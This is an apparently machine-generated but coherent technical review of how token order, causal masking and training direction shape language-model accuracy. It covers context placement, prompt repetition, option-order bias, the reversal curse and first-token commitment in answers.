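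These models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention mask. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) reports that a few hours of fine-tuning let an existing model use later tokens within a segment of the prompt, while it still generated its answer from left to right. Running both orders before and after this fine-tuning, with the question, options and context in one segment, would test the mask's effect within a single model.

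### Whether late context is any use

Ok and Lee also removed the passage. Across the 21 models, accuracy with the question and options alone was nearly the same as with the passage last, so the models got almost no benefit from having the evidence at the end of the prompt. In FalconMamba-7B, the late passage seemed to do slight harm, as accuracy was 54.0% with it and 56.8% without it.

This does not hold for every model or task. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model that Ok and Lee tested with its thinking mode off, scored 87.4% with the context first, 75.5% with it last and 66.4% without it. Late context gave it a little under half the benefit of early context.

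In another test, ten of the smaller models wrote short answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is a phrase in the passage. Their answers' word overlap with the correct answer averaged 61.2 out of 100 with the passage before the question, 49.5 with it after and 17.3 without it. The passage therefore helped almost three quarters as much after the question as before it. Perhaps this is because the model only has to find a phrase that fits the question, without the further comparison needed to choose among options, and the passage's hidden states can include information from the question when it comes first.

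### Interventions on the options

If options that cannot draw on the context cause the gap, then blocking that access should hurt the context-first prompt and restoring it should help the context-last one. Ok and Lee tried one way of blocking access and two ways of restoring it:

1. They blocked attention from the option tokens to the context in the context-first prompt. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.
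2. They ran both prompts and copied the options' hidden states from the context-first run into the context-last run, in the upper half of the layers. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%.
3. They repeated the options after the context in the context-last prompt. Accuracy rose to 62.8%.

The averages hide large differences between model families. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged across individual models.

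| Change | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the context from first to last | −13 | −16 | −14 |
| Blocking attention from options to context | −13 | −40 | −11 |
| Patching the options' hidden states | −1 | +9 | +7 |
| Repeating the options after the context | +8 | +7 | +11 |

In Llama and Gemma, blocking attention reduced accuracy about as much as moving the context did. This is good evidence for the mask explanation, especially since information from the context could still reach the options indirectly, through the question.

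In Qwen, the block lowered scores far more than the reordering it was supposed to imitate. Qwen2.5-3B's score on SciQ fell from 97.8% to 24.5% with the block, but only to 93.3% with the context last. The block must have disrupted something besides access to the evidence. Ok and Lee report in their summary that all three families had similar drops of 25 to 28 points, but their results for individual models do not support this.

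Patching worked best in Qwen3-4B, where it recovered 16.6 of the 18.1 points the model had lost. It had no effect on Llama on average, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.6 points. The cause of this difference is unclear.

Repeating the options improved every model's average score, and anyone can do it without access to the model's internals. The second copy of each option can draw on the question and the whole passage. Repetition also puts the options right before the model's answer, so some of the gain may come from recency.

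### Why the last token does not solve the problem

The final token can draw on the whole prompt whether the options or the evidence come first, so the model could compare the two at that token. This is an obvious objection to the mask explanation.

Ok and Lee reply that when the context comes last, the options' hidden states don't reflect the evidence, so the final token has to make all the comparisons itself in one pass through the layers. When the context comes first, the network can evaluate each option at that option's own position, and the final token only has to find the one that matched. They accept that an ideal network could make all the comparisons at the final token, so their formula limits what the options' hidden states can contain but does not prove that the model must answer incorrectly.

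The reply overlooks that when the passage comes last, its tokens can also draw on the options. The network could therefore compare the options with the evidence while processing the passage, before it reaches the final token. These models seem to make little use of that route, perhaps because their training did not teach them to. Unfamiliarity with this order would then be part of the same explanation as the mask, which makes the usual comparison impossible.

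This also helps explain why the interventions closed only part of the gap. Patching changed the options in the upper layers but left the question's hidden states independent of the context. Repeating the options didn't change the question's hidden states either, and accuracy stayed 6.5 points below the context-first score. The options' lack of access to the context cannot easily explain the remaining gap, because the second copy can draw on everything before it. However, the unusual format or the first copy of the options may have lowered accuracy.

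The position of the correct answer also affected the gap, which was 22.4 points when the answer was A and 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee attribute this to D being nearest to the context. But none of the four options can attend to a context that follows them, so the mask cannot explain the difference directly. A tendency to choose D when the evidence is hard to use could produce the same pattern.

Chain of thought gives the model new tokens that can draw on the whole prompt. When Ok and Lee asked the 21 models to think step by step, the gap shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points. Both scores fell, to 58.1% with the context first and 50.6% with it last, and the gap shrank because the context-first score fell further. The smaller gap is therefore weaker evidence that chain of thought fixes the problem than it appears. Ok and Lee also changed the scoring method for this test, so these scores are not strictly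 comparable with the earlier ones.

The results for Gemini 3 Flash are better evidence. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.9% when the context came last and from 87.4% to 92.9% when it came first, so the gap between the two orders fell from 11.8 points to 2.0.

### Repeating the whole prompt

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tried an even simpler remedy, sending the entire prompt twice in a row. The model can then process each word in the second copy using every word in the first, including those that come later in the prompt.

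In February and March 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested seven commercial models: two versions each of Gemini, GPT and Claude, and DeepSeek V3. Each model answered seven benchmarks without reasoning. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question before the options and once with it after, which made 70 combinations of model and test. Repeating the prompt gave significantly better results in 47 of these and significantly worse results in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant wins and about as many losses.

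Most of the pattern fits the mask explanation. Repetition helped more when the options came before the question, because in a single copy the options' hidden states cannot reflect a question that comes later. The largest reported gain was on NameIndex, a task Leviathan and colleagues designed for the purpose. The model receives 50 names and then a request for the 25th. In a single copy, the names' hidden states cannot reflect which position is requested. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 21.33% correctly with one copy and 97.33% with two.

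Repeating the prompt might help only because it gives the network more tokens to process. To test this, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated one, and accuracy did not improve. Length alone therefore does not explain the gains in these models, although some newer models do benefit from filler tokens, as a later section describes. The test does not show how much of the gain comes from access to later words and how much from processing the relevant words twice. Three copies often did much better than two on NameIndex and a similar task, even though words in the second copy can already draw on a complete copy of the prompt. This suggests that the additional processing also matters.

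*Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that repetition improves how models represent individual words. In sequence labelling, a model assigns a category to each word, and that category may depend on the words that follow. The paper found that repeating the text gave left-to-right models better representations for this task.

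Repeating only the question brought no gain in an earlier experiment by Shaier, cited by Leviathan and colleagues. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* retested several prompting techniques, including an instruction to reread the question, and raised doubts about whether their reported benefits hold in general.

### Repeating only part of the prompt

Sending everything twice doubles the memory that the model needs for the prompt. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, therefore repeated only the tokens that were hardest to predict. They measured the surprise of a token t as

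surprise(t) = −log P(t | earlier tokens)

and trained a small network to estimate which tokens would score highest. They appended the top 15% to the prompt after an instruction to pay attention to these key tokens.

Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% on seven benchmarks without repetition, 68.5% with the full prompt repeated and 68.3% with only selected tokens repeated. Selective repetition used 59% of the memory and 79% of the computation that full repetition needed to process the prompt. Repeating random tokens helped less than repeating the selected ones.

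Full repetition sometimes lowered accuracy in this study. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it reduced the score of Qwen2.5-3B from 62.5% to 60.3% and that of a small Gemma 4 model from 74.0% to 72.9%. Leviathan and colleagues' finding of no losses therefore does not hold for every model and test.

The success of selective repetition also complicates the explanation. A word can be surprising without its meaning depending on later text, and the appended list takes the words out of the sentences that gave them context. The list may work partly by emphasising important words. Appending the model's own summary also raised the average slightly, to 67.9%.

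### Models that restate the question

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties in 28 tests. The researchers suggest that reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt, so the model already has a second copy to use.

In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this habit in three open reasoning models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the models began their written reasoning by restating the question 71% to 86% of the time. One model was correct 63.8% of the time when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't, but the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

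An intervention gives stronger evidence. Hao and colleagues took failed answers that contained no restatement, kept the first half of each, and let the model continue, either directly or after they inserted the words "now I need to look back at the question again". The table gives the percentage of these failures that the model then solved.

| Model | Direct continuation | With the inserted phrase |
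|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, not trained to reason | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The phrase clearly helped the two reasoning models, by 10.4 and 7.9 points. It may have done so by making them return to the question, but showing this would require a comparison with a phrase that only interrupted the reasoning. The complete question was also already in the prompt before the models began to reason, so the benefit need not have come from the causal mask. Hao and colleagues' explanation is that the phrase brings attention back to the problem after a long stretch of text.

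They also fine-tuned models on the same solutions with and without an opening restatement of the question. The restatement raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 90.3% to 93.1%. It lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 80.5% to 78.2% under strict marking and made almost no difference under looser marking. Learning to restate the question therefore does not reliably improve every model.

### The order of worked examples

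Research on prompt order began largely with worked examples, which are solved problems placed in a prompt before the one the model has to answer. Ok and Lee credit Lu and colleagues with showing in 2022 that reordering the same examples could greatly change accuracy. That study proposed ways to find better orders but did not identify what inside the model caused the effect.

The causal mask gives example order some influence because later examples can draw on earlier ones, but not the reverse. We cannot infer from the mask which order should work best. What the examples have in common may also matter. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tests for this by arranging the same 25 examples in several ways, including shuffling them and grouping them by category in ascending or descending order.

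Examples can also teach a model to favour one answer letter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then B, then C, then D, and measured the difference between the best and worst of the four scores. Adding five worked examples increased this difference from 15 to 57 points in Qwen3-1.7B and from 2 to 10 in the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in the examples may have been unevenly spread across the letters.

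### Order effects that the mask does not explain

Models often change their answer when a tester only rearranges the options. This can happen because the model is unsure and switches between options, because it favours a particular letter or position, or both.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how to separate them. Ask a question with four options in each of its four rotations, so that every option appears once under every letter. A model that always chooses the zoo will choose each letter once. A model that always chooses A will pick a different option each time. Only questions on which the answer changes can therefore make the overall letter counts uneven, which gives

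unevenness of all letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The positional skew is how unevenly the model's choices are spread across the answer letters on those questions alone. Both forms of unevenness are measured as standard deviations.

Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were most common when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. The skew followed the model's general preference for certain letters, and correcting for that preference reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Ok and colleagues do not claim to know what happens inside the network, but uncertainty and a preference for certain letters can both exist without a causal mask.

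Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, found a large order effect in a model without a causal mask. The model, Laya, has 421 million parameters, lets every token attend to every other, and scores all the options in a single pass. Rearranging the options still changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions. The rate was 54% in the third of questions where it was least confident and 8% in the third where it was most confident.

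Fine-tuning on questions with shuffled options reduced the flip rate to 7.2%, compared with 11.4% when the same questions kept their options in a fixed order. The rate fell to 0.5% when Khan and L fine-tuned the model with a layout that gave all the options the same position numbers and prevented them from attending to one another. The flips in Laya therefore came from how the model encoded and used position. In an ordinary language model, the causal mask may also contribute, because it prevents the hidden states of option A from reflecting options B to D.

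Relabelling the options can help to distinguish a preference for certain letters from one for certain positions. As *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out, changing the labels should shift a preference for letters but not one for the first position.

Li and colleagues found that these effects are usually smaller in larger models and when models reason in writing. Without worked examples or reasoning, changing which letter labeled the correct answer shifted accuracy by 3.6 points in GPT-5.2 and 8.1 in DeepSeek-V4. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the shift to 1.5 points in DeepSeek-V4 but did not change it in GPT-5.2. Because written reasoning can reduce several kinds of order effect, its success on a reordered prompt does not by itself show that the causal mask caused the original error.

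## Questions asked in the opposite direction from training

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it could not answer. Rearranging the prompt would not obviously help, because the model reads the whole short question before it answers. The more likely cause is the training text, where many pages about Cruise go on to mention his mother but few start with her.

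*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a general failure in which a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn to complete "B is" with A.

### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training text, so they ran their main test on invented facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and 30 that put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. Another 30 facts about other people appeared in both orders, so the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in percent on new wordings.

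| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is low partly because a model has to match a whole description word for word, which is harder than matching a name.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models had learned the reverse link, but too weakly to produce the name. They gave each model the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less probable. Accuracy on reverse questions was also near zero in tests with smaller GPT-3 models, with Llama-7B, and with a much larger set of invented facts.

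In a test on real facts, GPT-4 was asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent from each of these pairs, it named the child in 33% of them, counting a pair as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. It therefore failed to reverse about two thirds of the facts it had just stated.

This second experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap. Nobody outside OpenAI could count how often each order appeared in the training text. These models are now old, but researchers were still studying the failure in newer ones in 2026.

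### What training on "A is B" changes

A model learns a sentence by predicting each part from what precedes it. For "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training raises the product

P(Tom Cruise) × P('s mother is | Tom Cruise) × P(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

The reverse question depends on P(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is), which is not among these factors. A network that learns each prediction separately may not be able to answer it, unlike a system that keeps related pairs in a table and can read them in either direction.

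On the usual account of recall, early layers add a subject's attributes to its hidden state. Training on the sentence about Cruise teaches the network to add his mother's name when it reads "Tom Cruise". To answer the reverse question, the network must add "Tom Cruise" when it reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but training on that sentence doesn't teach it to do so. Berglund and colleagues sketch the same explanation and call the training update "myopic" because it improves the current prediction without regard to later questions.

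Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove a version of this for a network with one layer. Write S(A→B) for the support that A in the input gives to B as the output. One training step on a text in which B follows A changes the supports as follows:

change in S(A→B) ∝ β × (1 − P(B))

change in S(B→A) = 0

Here β is the network's attention to A, and P(B) is the probability it currently assigns to B. The update shrinks as the network learns the fact, but it always strengthens the link from A to B and never changes the link from B to A. If a text contains only A and B and all supports start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary.

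Large models have many layers and undergo long training, so the proof does not apply to them directly. But the probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3 look much like what the proof predicts.

### Reversing a fact that stands in the prompt

GPT-4 could answer this kind of question when the prompt stated the fact. Given "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", a model does not need a stored link from mother to son, because both names are in the text. Attention can match the name in the question with its earlier occurrence, find the other name in that sentence, and copy it. The causal mask allows this because the fact comes before the question.

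Models have to learn this skill too. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on invented families. They then tested the networks on people who were not in the training data, using prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", where the correct completion is A. Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training families and at least 95% with 10,000. For pairs like father and son, it was only 14% when the training data had 10,000 families but one version of the paragraph about each family instead of ten. The team notes that a network could pass this test by matching names without understanding the relation, but the explanation above requires only name matching.

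### Whether this is a timing failure

In the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", the name is available from the bottom layer, so the model doesn't get it too late to answer. If the model has no link from her name to her son, getting the name sooner or processing it twice won't help. Back-patching and repeating the question should therefore do little, unless the model has a weak reverse link that they could strengthen.

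Order still matters, but its effect came during training, when it determined which link the network stored. The failure is therefore at least partly one of storage. It also meets the definition of an access failure used so far, since the model can state the fact when the question starts from Cruise. The two descriptions are compatible because the model has encoded the fact but lacks a link for retrieving it in the other direction.

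Researchers disagree about whether models lack the reverse association. Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Their main evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple choice, where the model only has to recognise the answer.

### What recognition proves

Suppose a question asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and the options are Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt, Matt Damon and Will Smith. A model that has only the link from son to mother can still answer correctly by recalling each option's mother and choosing the man whose mother is Pfeiffer. The same applies to the reverse questions that Calderon and colleagues used. Their options are candidates for the entity that the source text names first, so the model can recall from each one in the trained direction.

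Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide a good test of this objection in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, although they did not design it as one. They fine-tuned six open models on facts about the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues, then asked about each fact in both directions, as open-ended questions and as multiple choice with four options. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. The score for an open-ended answer is the percentage of the correct answer's words that it contains. Guessing would score 25% in multiple choice.

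| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 92–97 | 65–75 |
| Name first | the description | 0–4 | 65–78 |
| Description first | the name | 5–11 | 24–28 |
| Description first | the description | 85–94 | 22–31 |

The second row shows the same pattern that Calderon and colleagues found. The models could not produce the name, but they usually recognised it. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that models do understand that A and B are equivalent.

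The last two rows make that reading doubtful. If training on a fact in one order taught a model that the name and description were equivalent, it should recognise the answer whichever order it had seen. But when the description came first in training, the models did about as well as guessing. They succeed when they can get from a name to a description, which they can do for the names in the options if they were trained on name-first facts.

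The models' written recall fits this explanation. Lin and colleagues asked four of them to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The recalled fact usually began with a name, even when the question gave a description and names appeared only among the options. This happened in 82% to 97% of cases for name-first facts and 71% to 89% for description-first ones. In one example, LLaMA2-13B had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose him.

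This preference for starting from names can also lower scores. In the last row, the question contained the same description that let the models produce the name in an open question, yet they did no better than chance. Multiple-choice tests can therefore underestimate what a model knows as well as overestimate it. Lin and colleagues tried training for 20 passes through the data instead of three, and adding practice questions about other people, but neither helped with the original facts.

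Large commercial models may still have reverse links. GPT-5 produced most of the reverse answers in Calderon and colleagues' test without thinking or answer options, probably because much of Wikipedia's content also appears elsewhere in the other order. For the reverse questions it failed, success in multiple choice is weak evidence of a stored link. The probability of the correct answer in an open question would be better evidence, because an open question gives the model no candidate names. Berglund and colleagues measured this probability in the models they tested and found no trace of the reverse link.

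### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model might also fail to get from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A" because it does not know that "son" reverses "father". Zhu and colleagues designed their invented families to separate this cause from the effect of word order.

For the test families, they gave facts in one direction only, such as "A is the father of B". They could then ask two kinds of question:

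- "Who is the son of A?" needs the meaning of the inverse relation, but keeps the trained order from A to B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation word as the training text, but needs the order from B to A.

Under good training conditions, the networks could correctly answer questions like the one about the son more than 95% of the time, although these should have been the hard ones if missing meaning were the problem. Accuracy was far lower when the question reversed the trained order. The gap was similar for relations such as "friend", which read the same in both directions and need no inverse word. Reversed questions had lower accuracy even when the prompt stated the fact.

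This is strong evidence that a network can learn a relation and still fail to reverse a fact. The training text stated both directions for thousands of other families, so the networks had ample evidence that such relations are reversible. Berglund and colleagues' experiment was less conclusive because it included only 30 facts in both orders.

Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two directions comes from training, although they attribute it to "order bias in left-to-right AR decoding" (AR, or autoregressive, means that a model generates each word from the ones before it). When the training data stated people's jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), the gap almost disappeared, even though the networks still generated their answers from left to right.

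The study is limited to family relations, friendship and jobs, in sentences built from templates. The team also continued training GPT-2 small, an ordinary pretrained model, but did not test it for reversal failures.

### Training that predicts in both directions

If a one-way training signal causes the failure, training in both directions should repair it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues used every training text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%.

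What such training teaches is less obvious. The network might come to hold one fact that it can use in either direction, or it might store a second, separate link. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, argue for separate links. They compared three kinds of training:

1. Ordinary next-token prediction.
2. Masked training, in which a network without a causal mask fills in hidden words.
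3. A mixture in which an ordinary left-to-right model first reads a sentence with words hidden and then has to write out the full sentence.

The training data contained facts in both orders, except for a set of test facts that appeared only as "A > B", where ">" stands for a relation. The model had to complete the reverse statement, "B <", with A. Accuracy was near 0% with next-token prediction. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the other two methods.

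| Test | Masked training | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 |

On the two language tests, masked training used BERT-Large and the mixture used Gemma 3 4B, so the difference between the columns may come from the models.

The team then repeated the training without ever hiding A. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three tests. Seeing A and B together was not enough, even without a causal mask, because the network never had to predict A. In a related experiment, the team never hid B, and a masked network could not complete "A >" with B, although it had seen that exact sequence throughout training.

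They looked for a shared representation by comparing the hidden states from which the networks predicted the answer. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. They also tested whether a probe could use the difference between two facts' states to tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or some other fact. In the mixture model, the probe could not tell reversals from unrelated facts, and in the masked model it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity.

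The evidence from hidden states is weaker than the evidence from hiding A. One state has to produce B and the other A, so they might differ even if they drew on the same stored fact. Also, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, the probe could detect only linear patterns.

Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words, and seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They point out a gap in the usual explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to fill the blank in "[blank] is B", but the reverse question is "B is [blank]", and it is unclear why practice on one should help with the other.

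Their answer, again for a one-layer network, is that B's contribution to the score of A is a product:

contribution = attention from the blank to B × S(B→A)

In many modern models, position affects how much attention B gets but not the content B passes on. S(B→A) is then the same on either side, so training on one layout strengthens it for both. B's contribution in the reverse layout still depends on how much attention it gets there.

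To test this, the researchers trained one-layer networks on pairs in one order and changed only how the networks encode position. On ten-token sequences, accuracy in the reverse order was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the content. It was 43.1% with RoPE, a common method that keeps position separate from content, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which also keeps them separate and disturbs attention less. An ordinary left-to-right network scored 0%.

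They also fine-tuned 4- to 8-billion-parameter models on real facts in one direction. These are accuracies in percent on the reverse questions:

| Training facts | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | Dream 7B (diffusion) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 48.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Child to parent | 43.7 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| T-REx (general facts) | 81.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

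The "shared storage" of Jeon and colleagues and the "separate entries" of Coda-Forno and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. The two layouts share the link from B to A. The link from A to B is a different quantity in the same theory, and a model has to learn it separately. Both studies therefore imply that a model needs practice at predicting A.

They conflict on two details. Hiding only A did not work reliably in Coda-Forno and colleagues' masked network, as it should have if practice at filling in A were enough. The network also needed practice at predicting B. In addition, models that had learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", although a plain link from B to A should make A more likely whatever the relation. The models had therefore learned something tied to the relation. Jeon and colleagues say their theory does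 not cover how a model learns which reversals are valid.

### A repair without reversed facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to repair an ordinary left-to-right model without showing it any fact in reverse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples with three kinds of question:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times.
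- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice".
- "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob".

The last two statements, called the "identity bridge", are true by definition and contain no information about who married whom. With them in the training data, the model answered correctly about 50% of the time when asked for the wife of Bob, compared with about 0% after training only on "The husband of Alice is Bob".

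The proposed explanation is that training tends to find the simplest set of links that fits the data. A small case shows the idea. Put the links between Alice and Bob in a table, where x is the untrained link from Bob to Alice:

| | From Alice | From Bob |
|---|---|---|
| To Alice | 1 | x |
| To Bob | 1 | 1 |

The measure of simplicity is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Here it equals √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1, so the simplest table includes the reverse link. Without the identity facts, the two diagonal entries can be zero. The norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so the simplest table has no reverse link.

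Ma and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a one-layer network. They fix the attention weights and assume that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the link between the two relations is built into the network from the start.

In the real model, the repair worked only in some cases. Plain identity statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The version with "Alice's husband" may help because it gives the model two facts about one person, that his name is Bob and that his wife is Alice, which it can then apply to "Bob". Accuracy also fell as the names got longer, from near 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. The model often copied the name in the question and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

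This result contradicts the strict view that a model must practise predicting A from B, because no training question led from Bob to Alice. It is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that A must be a prediction target somewhere in training, since "Alice" is the answer to one of the bridge questions. The result also suggests that the reversal curse is not an unavoidable property of left-to-right models, though a test on a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 couples is limited evidence that the repair works in general.

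### Finding the answer by testing candidates

A model that can write before it answers has a way around a missing reverse link. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it can reason that the question is probably about someone famous, write down "Tom Cruise", recall his mother's name, and see that it matches. If it doesn't match, the model can try another name. This is what the options do in multiple choice, except that the model has to supply the candidates. Leaving false matches aside, its chance of success is roughly

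P(it proposes the right name) × P(it recalls the fact starting from that name)

For the celebrity pairs, the second factor is high because GPT-4 had named the parents itself. The difficulty is in proposing the right name, which should be easier when the answer comes from a short list, such as the list of countries, than when it could be anyone.

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking raised GPT-5's success by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones. The larger gain on reverse questions could come from the model listing candidate answers and testing each one, but the researchers did not report whether it did this. Reverse questions also had more room for improvement.

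*Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests a rival explanation. On simple factual questions, the written reasoning rarely contained a step-by-step path to the answer, and often mentioned facts on related topics. Writing about Pfeiffer's family or Hollywood might make "Tom Cruise" more likely even if the model never tests candidates. That analysis was not specific to reverse questions, where a search would be most useful.

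Models can write reasoning of the required kind. In *BARREL* (2025), a model generates training examples that consider several possible answers, challenge the evidence for each, and settle on one. But this is a method for training on factual questions in general, and its examples do not show what other models do unprompted. The closest direct evidence is still the written recall in Lin and colleagues' study, where models started from the names they were given.

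Qwen 3.5, which Jeon and colleagues call a reasoning-oriented model, scored low in their test, and they conclude that such models do not automatically escape the reversal curse. But the test limited every answer to 32 tokens, too few to work through a list of candidates. A fairer test would fine-tune a model on invented facts that give the name first, let it reason at length about the reverse questions, and record whether the right name appears as a candidate before the model settles on it. With only 30 invented people, a model that can list them could check every one.

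## Phrasing and the first word of the answer

A model that reasons in writing can write out several names before choosing one. When the prompt calls for only the answer, the first token is already part of the answer, and the tokens after it have to fit that beginning.

### Committing before the answer is complete

The probability of an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is a product:

P(answer) = P(y₁ | question) × P(y₂ | question, y₁) × P(y₃ | question, y₁, y₂) × …

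A model could in principle compare this product for many complete answers, but in ordinary use it doesn't. Under greedy decoding, which most of the experiments below use, it picks the most probable first token, adds it to the text and does the same for the next token.

The most probable first token does not always begin the most probable answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave accepted names for the cathedral about half of the probability, but this was split among several first tokens, with 24% for "Saint", 13% for "C" and 12% for "St". The model instead wrote "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, because that token had 31%.

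These probabilities come from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Rewording the question changes that state but not the parameters, so the stored fact stays the same. When two possible first words have similar probabilities, a small change in wording can reverse their order, and the model then builds the rest of the answer on the word that is now more likely.

### The same fact under two wordings

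Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, tested Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, with roughly four prompts for each type of fact. They selected facts that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with another. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but after "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote that this was not clear from the biographical information. The team sorted about 200 errors by hand and found that a little over half named a wrong entity, while the others were uncertain or irrelevant replies.

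The team then applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt. The first token of the correct answer ranked first in 31% of failures and 78% of successes, and it was among the top five in 57% of failures and 93% of successes. These figures come from the layer at which the correct token ranked first most often, averaged over the types of fact, so it could have ranked first at some layer in more than 31% of failures.

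The 78% is high partly because it covers only cases in which the model went on to produce the answer. The 31% is more informative. In these failures, the network ranked the right answer first in the middle layers and then lost it, so the answer did not arrive too late. Jiang and colleagues found that MLPs in the last layers tended to lower the score of the right token and raise that of the wrong one. In most of the other failures, the lens never showed the correct answer in the lead, which suggests that the wording failed to trigger retrieval.

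### Whether answers appear only in the last layers

Gao (2026) argues in *MechLens* that facts usually become readable only at the very end of the network. For 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gao used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the correct answer's first token was among the ten most probable. In Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of the answers did not reach the top ten before the last layer, which Gao calls "late crystallization". In four other models, the share ranged from 27% in Mistral-7B to 93% in Pythia-6.9B.

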